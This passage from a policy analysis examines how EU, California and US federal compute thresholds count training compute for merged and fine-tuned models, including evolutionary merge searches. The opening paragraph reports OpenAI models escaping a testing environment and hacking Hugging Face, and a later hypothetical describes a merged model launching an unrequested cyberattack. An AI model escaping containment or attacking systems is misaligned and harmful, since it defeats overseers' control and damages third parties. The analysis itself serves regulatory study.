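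Neither state appears to have published guidance on merged models or brought an enforcement case that tests these definitions. Debate over SB 53 in 2026 has focused on a different gap. OpenAI's models escaped a testing environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI then asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). SB 53 did not cover the hack, and its author, Scott Wiener, called that omission a mistake (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). If legislators reopen the law to fix its incident rules, they could also settle the status of merged models.

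The department must align its recommendations with any definition in federal law or regulation, as far as that fits SB 53's purposes, so a federal rule on derivatives could also determine California's.

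## United States federal thresholds: revoked rules and pending bills

As of December 2026, no federal compute threshold is in force. The Biden administration set thresholds in an executive order and an export rule, and the Trump administration dropped both. Later laws and bills took their figure of 10^26 operations from the executive order. Several bills in Congress contain a threshold, but none has passed.

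### Executive Order 14110 and the Commerce Department's rules

President Biden's October 2023 order applied to "dual-use foundation models" and defined them in two ways, as *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* explains. The broad definition covered large, general models that were good at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon, or that someone could easily modify to be good at them. The interim definition, which companies were to use until the Commerce Department wrote its own technical conditions, covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 if the training data were mainly biological sequences, such as DNA.

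Under the broad definition, a harmless model could qualify because of what other people could turn it into. But the duty to report to the government depended on the placeholder, which had no rule for modified models and counted only the computing power a model "was trained using". For the average of two light fine-tunes of a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 FLOP, the total was zero if that phrase meant only training done on the merged model itself. If it included the parents' training, the total was at least 2.01 × 10^26, and a company that made the average might have had to report it.

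Ignoring inherited compute could make the order stricter at the biological threshold. Suppose a developer takes a language model trained with 6 × 10^24 FLOP and trains it on DNA and protein sequences with another 2 × 10^23. If only the new training counts, the developer has used mainly biological data and is over the 10^23 threshold. If all the training counts, the total is 6.2 × 10^24, about 97% of it spent on ordinary text, so the biological threshold no longer applies and the model is far below the general threshold of 10^26.

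In September 2024, the Commerce Department proposed its own rule, which would have required companies to report any training run above 10^26 operations. The proposal defined training as a process in which a model learns from data using computing power, including fine-tuning. Averaging weights uses no data, so merging models this way would not have counted as a training run, however much compute went into the original models. The threshold also applied to each run separately, so two companies could have stayed under it by splitting a model's training between them. Commerce never finalized the rule, and President Trump revoked the executive order behind it in January 2025.

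The Biden administration issued the export rule that same month, in its last days. The rule would have required a license to export the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. It exempted published weights, so it would not have covered someone who merged published models and published the result, however the compute was counted. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule, days before companies had to comply.

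### How two House texts define a modified model

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act in June 2026. The 269-page draft came out days after President Trump signed an executive order setting up voluntary reviews of frontier models (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

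The U.S. House of Representatives' draft *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) uses the same 10^26 figure as the state laws, and its definition of a frontier model largely matches theirs, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. However, the wording on modifications differs. SB 53 counts changes to "a preceding foundation model", meaning the parent, while the draft counts the original training run "of such model" and later changes that its developer "applies to such model". The total under the draft therefore depends on when a modified model becomes a different model.

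The draft defines an AI model as a set of weights that define a particular mathematical function. Read literally, this means any change to the weights creates a new model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP and a second company trains it further with 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If the further training counts as the original training run of a new model, that model's total is 2 × 10^25 FLOP. If it counts only as a modification of the first model, the total could be 1.1 × 10^26 FLOP, which is over the threshold.

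A developer who averages models could even argue that the result is not an AI model at all, because the draft requires a model's weights to come from "a machine learning process on training data". The drafters can't have meant that any change to the weights creates a new model. Every gradient step changes the weights, so fine-tuning would always produce a new model, and companies could reset their compute totals whenever they liked.

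Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in July. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026) describes the bill as part of the same framework, but the bill's wording on derivatives is better. The U.S. House of Representatives text drops the definition of a model as a set of weights and refers to a 2020 statute instead. It also adopts SB 53's phrase about a preceding foundation model, so a fine-tuned copy of a frontier model seems to remain a frontier model.

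Another problem with both House texts is that they count any "other substantial modification" toward the total, but define that term as a significant change in how a frontier model "is deployed" that requires a new assessment of catastrophic risk. The examples include releasing a model's weights and adding a feature. This definition suits another part of the FRONTIER Act, which requires a transparency report before a frontier developer deploys a substantially modified model. It makes little sense for counting compute, since releasing weights takes no training. SB 53 avoids this problem by leaving "material modification" undefined.

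The definition of "substantial modification" is also circular. It covers only changes to a frontier model, but the term helps determine whether a model is a frontier model. If a developer joins two unrelated models of 6 × 10^25 FLOP each as experts, neither parent is a frontier model, so joining them can't be a "substantial modification". The developer might then claim that only one parent's original training run counts.

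The better answer is still 1.2 × 10^26, because the FRONTIER Act's main test is the computing power used to train the model, and the list of what this "includes" need not be complete. Under the federal Dictionary Act, singular words also cover the plural unless the context indicates otherwise.

Under the bill, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write criteria for substantial modifications. These could address merging, for example by stating that combining a chatbot with a programming model adds a feature. However, *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that a regulation can clarify a statute's definition but generally can't override it, and courts no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute as they once did. The Under Secretary would have trouble extending "substantial modification" to parent models below 10^26 operations,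 because the bill limits the term to frontier models. Congress could more simply use a different term in the compute definition.

### Who would have duties under the FRONTIER Act

Like California's SB 53, the FRONTIER Act defines frontier developers separately from frontier models. A frontier developer is an entity that has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model "using a quantity of computing power" that meets the threshold. As in California, this wording most naturally refers to the entity's own training, which would exclude almost everyone who fine-tunes or merges downloaded models.

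The summary of the bill from Rep. Lori Trahan's office omits the compute condition and describes a frontier developer as any entity that has trained, or begun training, a frontier model. A regulator who wanted to cover companies that fine-tune other developers' models could cite the summary, but a court would give more weight to the bill's text.

The heavier duties depend on spending as well as revenue. To be a large frontier developer, a company and its affiliates must have had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the previous 36 months. The top tier raises these thresholds to $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in spending. This combined test suits derivative models better than California's revenue test does. A large bank that merges downloaded models may spend little on AI, so it could stay out of both tiers even if a court found it to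 be a frontier developer.

The narrow definition of a frontier developer leaves a gap in the bill's emergency powers. According to the summary, the Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a frontier developer's work on a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. No federal official could restrict a frontier model on those grounds in any other way. If a hobbyist averaged two fine-tunes of a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations, the result would be a frontier model, but the hobbyist would not be a frontier developer. The Secretary could not order the hobbyist to take the model down, and the bill would seem to bar other federal officials from doing so on the same grounds.

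The Under Secretary would have to review the threshold at least every two years and take advances in algorithms into account. Such advances are a reason to lower the threshold, but the bill only allows increases. Under a 2025 bill that also uses 10^26, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*, the Secretary of Energy could propose a new definition of the systems covered, but Congress would have to approve it by joint resolution. That would be slower, but the new definition could deal with derivatives directly.

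The table applies four federal measures to a merged model. A small company that has never trained a large model made it by averaging the weights of two light fine-tunes of a base model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations.

| Measure | Compute counted for the average | Duties for the small company | Status, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 | Unclear: about 0, or at least 2.01 × 10^26 | Possibly a report to the government | Revoked January 2025 |
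| Commerce's proposed reporting rule | None, because averaging is not a training run | None | Never finalized |
| Great American AI Act draft | About 0 if read literally; over 2 × 10^26 on a more sensible reading | None if revenue is $50 million or less | Discussion draft |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | Over 2 × 10^26 | None, unless inherited compute makes the company a frontier developer | Bill; not passed |

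### Three bills from late 2026

Trahan has since revised the FRONTIER Act, and Obernolte is not formally on the new version. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy have released a discussion draft of the SAFE AI Act, and Senator Adam Schiff has introduced the MONITOR Act. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. All would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for evaluating advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones.

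None of the three would pre-empt stronger state laws, which is a large change from the July version of the FRONTIER Act. California's and New York's definitions could therefore still apply alongside a federal one. If the definitions treated inherited compute differently, the same merged model could exceed the threshold under one definition but not another.

The MONITOR Act would require developers to get government approval before releasing an advanced model. Hashim and colleagues describe this as formalizing what the Trump administration already does. The status of derivatives is more urgent under a licensing law than under a transparency law, because a developer who misjudges a merged model's status may release it without the required approval, rather than fail to publish a report. A small team that averages two public fine-tunes would need to know beforehand whether the merged model requires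 its own approval or is covered by the base model's.

Hashim and colleagues consider the SAFE AI Act the strongest of the three. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies use or release them. It would also allow the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation to require limits on how fast capabilities grow or on "inputs to the development of frontier models".

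The choice between those two kinds of limit would matter a great deal for merging. If the center limited new training compute, a company could still combine models it already had, because merging uses almost no new compute. A limit on inherited compute might prevent that, but it could also block a model made by averaging others even if it is no more capable than they are. A limit on capabilities would avoid both problems if the center could measure capabilities well.

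The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. Suppose someone averages two companies' fine-tunes of a third company's base model, and the result carries out a cyberattack that nobody asked for. Each company could argue that the merged model was not its own, and the person who averaged the weights could reply that the dangerous ability came from the base model. Lawmakers would need to decide how responsibility passes to derivative models, separately from how to count their training compute.

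Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take effect only after 18 months, although the Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost immediately. The current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The sponsors would have to reintroduce their bills and could fix the definitions when they do. The White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors.

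### The dispute over 10^25

On November 30, 2026, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, criticized a proposal for a lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP. According to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), Sacks put the leading models at about 10^27, a hundred times higher. He argued that smaller developers would have to pay for safeguards meant for much more advanced systems, and that well-funded companies could absorb the cost more easily.

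The figure most likely comes from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Sacks was responding to a call for federal legislation by its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and had made the same criticism six weeks earlier. In that earlier post, reproduced in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he warned that an "Anthropic-written safety bill" would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) reports that an Anthropic spokesperson confirmed that the draft bill represents the company's June policy framework.

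Anthropic (2026) proposes 10^25 in that framework as one of two conditions. A developer would also need to have more than $500 million a year in AI revenue or spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. The company bases these figures on its current understanding of what it takes to train a potentially dangerous model. It adds that the necessary compute may fall, in which case a threshold based on capabilities might make sense.

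The second condition addresses much of Sacks's objection, if the draft bill keeps it. An independent developer or a typical startup would fall far below both figures. His objection is stronger for startups that later succeed, because they can reach $500 million in revenue without training anything close to a leading model. By then, though, they could afford to test their models. Amodei had already rejected the charge that Anthropic favors large companies. Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026) reports that he said in August that Anthropic tries hard to make proposals that slow frontier developers down.

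Safety advocates criticized the same draft as too weak. It would let the government block a model only for a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of death or serious injury to more than 50 people. Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that this limit could make a dangerous release legally harder to stop than it is now. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic then agreed to revise the bill.

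Neither side has focused on derivatives, where the lower threshold would most affect companies that don't train large models themselves. Suppose a software company earns $600 million a year from AI products and averages two light fine-tunes of the 400-billion-parameter model from the earlier examples, which took 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP to train. A 10^26 threshold wouldn't cover the company even if both parents' totals were added in full, because they sum to about 7.2 × 10^25. A 10^25 threshold would cover it under every rule that includes inherited compute, but not if only new compute counts.

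Anthropic's framework applies to companies that develop models "requiring more than" 10^25 training FLOP, which leaves open whether a merged model's total includes the compute used to train its parents. A regulator could reasonably say that the merged model required that training because nobody could have made it without the parents. The software company could reply that developing its own model required almost no training.

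The framework relies less on compute after a company is covered. A covered company would publish a system card, which describes a model's abilities and safety tests, when it releases a covered model that is materially more capable than its earlier releases in one of four risk areas, or has materially weaker safeguards. The software company could average two fine-tunes without publishing a new card if the result was no more dangerous than its existing models, but it would have to publish one if the merge removed the model's refusals of dangerous requests.

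## Merge search and other compute spent on running models

Averaging two models takes almost no arithmetic, but working out how much of each to use can take far more. A bad mix can be worse than either original model. Many developers now use a merge search, in which a program builds hundreds or thousands of candidate models with different mixes and runs each one on test questions. Neither the EU AI Act nor California's SB 53 has a specific rule for this compute.

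### How an evolutionary search finds a recipe

The best-known method comes from Sakana AI, a company in Tokyo. In *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2025), Akiba, Shing and colleagues tried to make a model that could solve math problems in Japanese. They chose three parent models with 7 billion parameters each, one good at Japanese and two good at math in English. All three were fine-tuned from Mistral 7B, so their weights were suitable for averaging.

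Six numbers described each recipe, two for each parent. One set how strongly to apply the parent's changes to the base, and the other set what share of those changes to keep. The search then repeated four steps:

1. Draw a small batch of recipes at random from around the current best guess.
2. Build a candidate model from each recipe.
3. Run every candidate on 1,069 math problems in Japanese and count the correct answers.
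4. Move the best guess toward the recipes that scored highest, and adjust how widely to spread the next batch.

An answer counted as correct only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. Akiba and colleagues scored 1,000 candidates, kept the highest-scoring one, and tested it on 250 problems that the search had not used.

They also searched for a good order of layers, which is a form of splicing. They lined up the two parents' combined 64 layers three times, giving 192 positions, and the search switched each position on or off. It also adjusted the scaling of the signal passing from one layer to the next. The search ran for 100 generations of 128 candidates, or 12,800 candidates in all.

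| Model | Score on the 250 test problems |
|---|---|
| Japanese parent | 9.6% |
| First math parent | 18.4% |
| Second math parent | 30.0% |
| Best merge without a search | 35.2% |
| Best fine-tune of a single parent | 43.2% |
| Merge with searched layer order | 36.4% |
| Merge with searched mixing numbers | 52.0% |
| Both searches combined | 55.2% |

The best merge made without a search used the same method and parents as the 52.0% model, but took its settings from a popular guide. Finding better values for six numbers therefore raised the score by about 17 points. The merge found by the search also scored higher than models fine-tuned on the same 1,069 problems, although each fine-tuned model started from one parent and the merge combined three. The difference between 52.0% and 55.2% could easily be due to chance, since the test had only 250 problems.

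### Cheaper searches since 2024

*MERGE³* (Mencattini, Minut and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a search testing 1,000 candidates on a thousand problems each would take 62 days on a single Nvidia 4090, a high-end gaming card. The paper's method instead tries 175 candidates on between 20 and 100 randomly chosen problems each. It then estimates how each candidate would have done on the full set, using a statistical method from exam design that gives every question a difficulty and every test-taker a set of abilities. To make this work with so few problems, the paper assumes that a merged model's abilities are a weighted mix of its parents' abilities.

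This cuts the compute from about 4 × 10^18 FLOP to 7.7 × 10^16, a factor of about 50, and the time to between 10 and 21 hours. The searches that used less compute produced models that scored between 34% and 42% on Japanese math, compared with 49% for Sakana's model, although the paper's abstract describes performance as preserved.

*Mergenetic* (2025) describes a free library for combining different merging methods and search algorithms on one consumer graphics card. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, calls evolutionary algorithms the dominant approach. Bayesian optimization uses earlier scores to predict which recipes are worth trying, but the survey finds it better suited to choosing mixing numbers than layer order. Searches remain small enough for hobbyists to run, and *Model Merging* (2026) puts one using the MERGE³ method at roughly a day on a 4090.

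*Competition and Attraction Improve Model Fusion* (Abrantes, Lange and Tang, 2025) describes M2N2, a later Sakana method that keeps an archive of models and merges two of them at a time. If the new model beats the worst one in the archive, it joins the archive and can be used in later merges. The method tends to choose pairs in which the second model does well on the questions the first gets wrong.

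One test of the search method merged a math model with one trained to shop on websites. The merged model averaged 63.5 across the two skills, compared with 47.6 for the better parent. A search that adjusted only the mixing numbers for each layer reached 49.1 with the same 1,000 evaluations. Each search took about 24 hours on four Nvidia H100 data center chips.

### What a search costs

Running a model takes about 2 FLOP per parameter per token, so the cost of a search is roughly

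search FLOP ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

Suppose a developer tries 1,000 candidates with 7 billion parameters each, on 1,000 questions that take 500 tokens apiece to read and answer. The candidates process 5 × 10^8 tokens, so the search takes

2 × (7 × 10^9) × (5 × 10^8) = 7 × 10^18 FLOP

This is close to the 4 × 10^18 operations that Mencattini and colleagues give for Sakana's search. Their figure implies about 270 tokens per problem. Building the candidate models adds almost nothing, since averaging two such models a thousand times takes about 2 × 10^13 operations.

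A search could use much more compute if a developer wanted a merged model to do long tasks, such as fixing faults in large programs. If 1,000 candidates with a trillion active parameters (those used for each token) were each run on 2,000 tasks of 500,000 tokens, they would process a trillion tokens in total and use about 2 × 10^24 FLOP. The true figure would be higher because the formula omits the compute used to compare tokens with one another, which matters more in long texts.

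| Threshold | FLOP | Search with 7 billion parameters | Search with a trillion active parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, lower fallback for modifiers | 3.3 × 10^22 | 1/4,800 of it | 60 times it |
| EU, general-purpose model | 10^23 | 1/14,000 | 20 times |
| EU, higher fallback for modifiers | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1/480,000 | 3/5 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10^25 | 1/1,400,000 | 1/5 |
| California, frontier model | 10^26 | 1/14,000,000 | 1/50 |

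The EU's general-purpose figure was still current in July 2026, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026). The smaller search uses too little compute to matter at any threshold. At peak speed, the chips that Abrantes and colleagues used could have done at most about 3.4 × 10^20 operations in a day, or 1/290 of the general-purpose figure. The larger search passes some of the thresholds by itself, but a model of that size would usually have taken far more compute to train.

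The EU's one-third criterion compares a modification's compute with the original model's training compute. If the original has P parameters and its developer trained it on D tokens, and candidates of the same size process S tokens, the search's share is

(2 × P × S) / (6 × P × D) = S / (3 × D)

This is more than a third only if S is larger than D. A search therefore makes someone a provider under the criterion only if the candidates process more tokens than the original model was trained on. For a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 2 trillion tokens, that would take more than 4,000 searches like the smaller one.

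Counting the search would rarely push a merged model over the systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 FLOP either. The average of three 70-billion-parameter fine-tunes from the earlier examples totals 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP when the shared base is counted once. A search would have to process about 26 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, nearly twice as many as the base was pre-trained on.

### Whether the EU's total includes the search

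While California's SB 1047 was pending, Harned warned that evolutionary merging could make a model's training compute harder to determine. The European Commission's July 2025 guidelines mention merging but not the search for a merge recipe, so whether the compute spent on that search counts depends on the guidelines' general rules.

A merge search fits recital 111's "activities and methods" well, because the developer runs it only to get a better model. It also fits the Commission's general rule of counting any compute that contributed to the model's capabilities.

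Merge search closely resembles the case in paragraph 120, where the European Commission counts the compute spent generating synthetic samples that are later discarded. The Commission reasons that a provider who trains on the best 10 of 100 samples needed all 100 to find them. Similarly, a developer who builds 1,000 candidate merges and keeps the best one could not have found it without running the other 999, or at least many of them.

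Paragraph 122 excludes "purely diagnostic processes" such as model evaluations, but only if they do not enhance capabilities. Running a candidate on test questions is a model evaluation, but a merge search uses the scores to choose the next recipes and the final model, so a developer probably could not rely on this exclusion to leave the search out.

The same paragraph excludes compute that helps "only through lessons learnt by humans", such as exploratory research that leads to more efficient training. This gives the developer a better argument, because a search over six mixing numbers resembles the small experiments that companies run to choose settings for a large training run, which the Commission seems willing to ignore. If the 999 rejected candidates count, an automated search for training settings might have to count too.

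That may be the right result. The exclusion depends on a human learning from the experiment, and in an automated search the program acts on the scores without anyone looking at them. A merge search also differs from experiments with small test models because one of its candidates becomes the product, while the company discards a test model after learning from it.

Sakana's project illustrates which compute would count and which would not. Akiba and colleagues chose their merging method after some preliminary experiments, which look like exploratory work. Running 1,000 candidates on the 1,069 problems would count. The final test on 250 other problems was diagnostic, because it did not affect which model they kept. For the layer search, they used a separate set of 200 problems to decide which version to keep, so running the models on those would also count.

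It is less clear whether compute counts when a hobbyist tries 20 recipes by hand and uploads the best, because a human reads the scores. Those runs probably count too, because the hobbyist used them to choose which weights to release. Otherwise, a company could avoid counting its search by having an employee approve each batch.

In their Joint Research Centre study, Heim and co-authors take a narrower approach. They would count only direct parameter updates and computation that creates training inputs dependent on the model's current state. They would normally leave out discarded branches and outputs that never feed into a gradient. This test would exclude most of a merge search, although they evidently wrote it with ordinary training in mind. Under the Commission's broader wording, the search belongs in the cumulative total.

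### Whether a search updates parameters

It is harder to say whether a merge search counts toward the general-purpose threshold of 10^23, which covers only compute "directly contributing to parameter updates".

In Sakana's first method, the program builds every candidate from the same three parents. Only the six numbers in the recipe change between batches, so one could say that the search updates a recipe and not a model. The annex to the guidelines also describes training as a series of forward and backward passes, and one of its formulas multiplies the number of full passes by the operations in each. A merge search has no backward passes, so that formula gives zero.

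But the forward pass in ordinary training doesn't change any weights either. It measures the error used to make the next adjustment. The scores in a merge search are used in much the same way, though more crudely. The formula is only an example, and providers may use other methods.

An experiment by Abrantes and colleagues makes it hard to argue that only gradient steps update a model's parameters. They started with small networks that had 19,210 random weights and could not recognize handwritten digits. By repeatedly merging networks, adding random noise and keeping the better results, they produced a working digit classifier without any gradient steps. If only gradient steps counted, nobody trained this classifier, which can't be right. The experiment does not offer an easy way around a threshold, because random changes do not work well on large models. The researchers left out the noise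 when they merged language models for that reason.

Sakana's M2N2 searches on language models are also easier to describe as updating parameters than its earlier searches, because each new model can be built from the results of previous merges. But it would be odd for the legal count to depend on whether a program merges its own earlier results or returns to the original parents each time. The more sensible reading counts both kinds of search, though a developer could reasonably argue that "directly" excludes compute spent on scoring a model only to help choose a merge recipe.

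### California and a rule limited to gradient steps

Under SB 53, a developer could argue that the only "material modification" in a merge search is the final merge, and that the rejected candidates were never applied to anything. A regulator could answer that the statute counts the compute used for the modification, and that the developer used the search to find it. SB 53 also lists reinforcement learning, which suggests that the legislature did not mean to count only gradient computations.

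The argument currently has little practical effect in California. Under the narrow reading of "frontier developer", a person would have to use more than 10^26 operations of their own to qualify. A search using a model with a trillion active parameters would have to process 50 trillion tokens to reach that threshold. Even then, it would be debatable whether the person had "trained" a model.

Some definitions of training, such as those in SB 1047 and the Commerce Department's proposed reporting rule, exclude plain averaging because it uses no data. A search may still qualify as training under these definitions because it exposes every candidate to test questions and changes the next recipes based on the results.

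Lawmakers could avoid these questions by counting only gradient steps. Developers could easily calculate the figure, and nobody would need to decide which experiments were exploratory. But the rule would give strange results for Sakana's models. Assuming 500 tokens per problem, the best fine-tune in the comparison took about 4.5 × 10^16 FLOP. The search used more than a hundred times as much compute and produced a better model, but only the fine-tune's compute would count.

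### The comparison with reinforcement learning

A rule that counts only gradient steps would also miss much of the compute in reinforcement learning, which developers use to improve reasoning and other skills. The model generates several answers to a problem, and a checking program or a second model scores them. A gradient step then makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. The generating and scoring stages are the same as in a merge search.

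Generating a token takes 2 FLOP per parameter, and training on it takes 6. If the developer trains once on every token the model generates, generation accounts for a quarter of the compute. If the developer keeps only one answer in ten, generation takes 20 FLOP for every 6 used in training, or 77% of the total.

Running a model to generate its training data can account for almost all of the compute used to develop it. Heim and co-authors give the example of AlphaGo Zero, a Go program that learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP, because the program explored many possible continuations, while training on the move took about 10^11 FLOP. They would count all of this compute, since the moves depended on the model's current state and would have been much less useful for training a different model.

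The Commission's guidelines treat language models similarly. The answers a model generates during reinforcement learning are usually private synthetic data, so the provider counts the compute used to generate them, including those it discards. This compute is a growing share of the total. Heim and co-authors report that DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, used about 20% of its compute after pre-training, and note that companies have published little about how this stage works.

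In reinforcement learning, gradients adjust billions of weights, whereas Sakana's search adjusted six numbers, so the same amount of compute may teach a model much more through reinforcement learning. But compute thresholds have never measured how efficiently a developer used each operation. A regulator who counts the compute spent on rejected answers in reinforcement learning has no good reason to ignore the compute spent on rejected candidate merges in a search.

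A merge search can use far more compute if a second model scores the candidates' answers. If a 400-billion-parameter model grades the answers in the smaller merge search, reading the same 5 × 10^8 tokens takes 4 × 10^20 FLOP, which is 57 times the compute used to run the candidates. The Commission excludes the compute for training a reward model, but its list of exclusions does not mention the compute for running one. Under the general rule, that compute probably counts, because the grades help to improve the final model.

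### Answering users after release

Once a company releases a model, it runs the same forward passes to answer users. This can soon use more compute than training did. If a 7-billion-parameter chatbot answers 100 million questions a day at 500 tokens each, it uses about 2.6 × 10^23 FLOP in a year, three times the compute used to train it. Including this would make the total depend on how much people use the model, so a model could pass the EU's general-purpose threshold without changing.

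Recital 111 avoids this by referring to activities meant to enhance the model before deployment. Letting a model reason for longer before it answers doesn't count either. It can produce much better answers, but the weights stay the same. Heim and co-authors consider this one reason the link between pre-training compute and ability has weakened.

It is less clear whether the compute used to generate a chatbot's replies counts when the company later trains on those conversations. The replies are private synthetic data, and read literally, paragraph 120 would count the compute that produced them. But the company generated them to answer users, and the recital covers only activities intended to improve the model. For a trillion tokens of replies from a 400-billion-parameter model, the two readings differ by 8 × 10^23 FLOP.

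A company could also run a merge search on its users by giving them different candidate models and using their ratings to decide which merge recipes to try next. Each forward pass would then both help produce an answer for a user and guide the search. The Commission treats a model's lifecycle as continuing after release, so the company could not exclude the search compute just because an earlier version was already on the market. It would still have to decide how much of the compute was for the search and how much it would have used to serve those users anyway.

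## Finding out the parents' compute

Every counting rule except the one that counts only new compute requires a compute figure for each parent model. Someone who merges downloaded models has to get those figures from other developers. Under EU law, most providers of general-purpose models must record their training compute, but they have to show it only to regulators. Many open-source developers do not have to record it.

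### What providers record and who sees it

Under *Annex XI* of the AI Act, a provider's technical documentation includes the computational resources used for training, such as the number of FLOP, and the training time. The AI Office and national authorities can request it. The European Commission's *Annex XII* page lists what a provider must give to companies that build the model into their own AI systems. The list includes the number of parameters, but not the training compute or the amount of training data.

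Providers can show that they comply by following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice. Its *Model Documentation Form* specifies how much detail each recipient gets.

| Information | AI Office | National authorities | Companies building on the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | Two significant figures | Order of magnitude | Nothing |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | Nothing |
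| Number of parameters | Two significant figures | A range, such as 50 to 100 billion | The same range |
| Names of parent models | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Proof of the model's identity, such as a secure hash | Where available | Where available | Nothing |

Companies that build on a merged model therefore learn the names of any parents that were general-purpose models already on the market, but not how much compute any parent took to train. Even the national authorities' figure is too rough for merges, because two parents that are each in the range from 10^24 to 10^25 could total anything from 2 × 10^24 to nearly 2 × 10^25.

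Providers who sign the European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) agree to supply, on request, further information that a company needs to understand the model and comply with the Act, normally within 14 days. A company that merges two models could reasonably argue that it needs the parents' compute to check its own total against 10^25. But the provider can object that the figure is a trade secret, and the commitment covers only companies that put models into AI systems, not a hobbyist who merges two models and uploads the result.

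The open-source exemption is a bigger obstacle, because most merges start from models that anyone can download. The European Commission's *Article 53* page shows that exempt providers have neither documentation duty and need only a copyright policy and a public summary of training data. To qualify, a provider must publish the weights and basic information about the model under a free and open-source license. A license does not qualify if, for example, it allows only research use or requires separate permission above a certain number of users.

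Models with systemic risk do not qualify for the exemption, so it covers the parents whose compute is hardest to count. In the earlier example of two models joined as experts, neither parent's developer would have to document the compute if the models were open-source, but the person joining them would need both figures to know that the result is over the threshold. The fallback for modifiers who cannot find out the original model's compute applies only to the one-third criterion, not to the combined total.

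The AI Office is better placed to get the figures. Open-source providers still have to cooperate with it, and it sent providers its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (2026). But the Act's confidentiality rules apply to what the Office learns, so it cannot simply pass the figures on.

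### Two ways to estimate the figure

A developer who cannot get a parent's figure may be able to estimate it. The European Commission lets providers choose their own method and describes two in the annex to its guidelines. The first starts from the hardware:

training FLOP = chips × seconds of use × peak speed × average utilization

Utilization is the share of the chips' peak speed that the training run achieved. In one of the annex's examples, the developer of an image generator reported 200,000 chip-hours on Nvidia A100s. The Commission takes the peak speed as 3 × 10^14 FLOP/s and assumes 50% utilization:

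200,000 × 3,600 × (3 × 10^14) × 0.5 ≈ 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP

The annex rounds this to 10^23. The result depends heavily on the assumed utilization, and developers often do not publish the actual figure. At 35% utilization, the total would be 7.6 × 10^22, which is under the general-purpose threshold instead of slightly over it.

The second method is the formula that multiplies parameters by tokens by six. The annex applies it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

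6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 FLOP

This method usually suits merging better, because anyone with a model's weights can count its parameters. The number of tokens is harder to find, and the model's size is a poor guide to it. Another model in the annex has less than a sixth as many parameters but took 1.3 × 10^23 FLOP to train, because its developer used 36 trillion tokens.

The size of the dataset can mislead too. The annex includes a model with a dataset of only 61 billion tokens, but its developer went through the dataset 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. An outsider who estimated the compute from the dataset's size alone would underestimate it by a factor of 164.

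The work of comparing tokens with one another, which the formula omits, adds roughly n/(12d) to the total in a standard design, where n is the length of each text in tokens and d is the model's width, meaning how many numbers represent each token. For a width of 8,192, the extra work is about 8% with texts of 8,192 tokens and 133% with texts of 131,072. (A footnote in the annex compares n/12 with the number of parameters instead of the width. This looks like a slip, since practically every language model would pass that test.)

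### The 30% margin

A provider's estimate must be accurate, in the provider's best judgment, to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and the uncertainty.

Suppose a developer estimates that the distinct training runs behind a merged model total 9 × 10^24 FLOP. The margin of error is 2.7 × 10^24 FLOP either way, so the true total could be from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.17 × 10^25 FLOP. The estimate is acceptable and under the EU's systemic-risk threshold, even though the true total may be over it.

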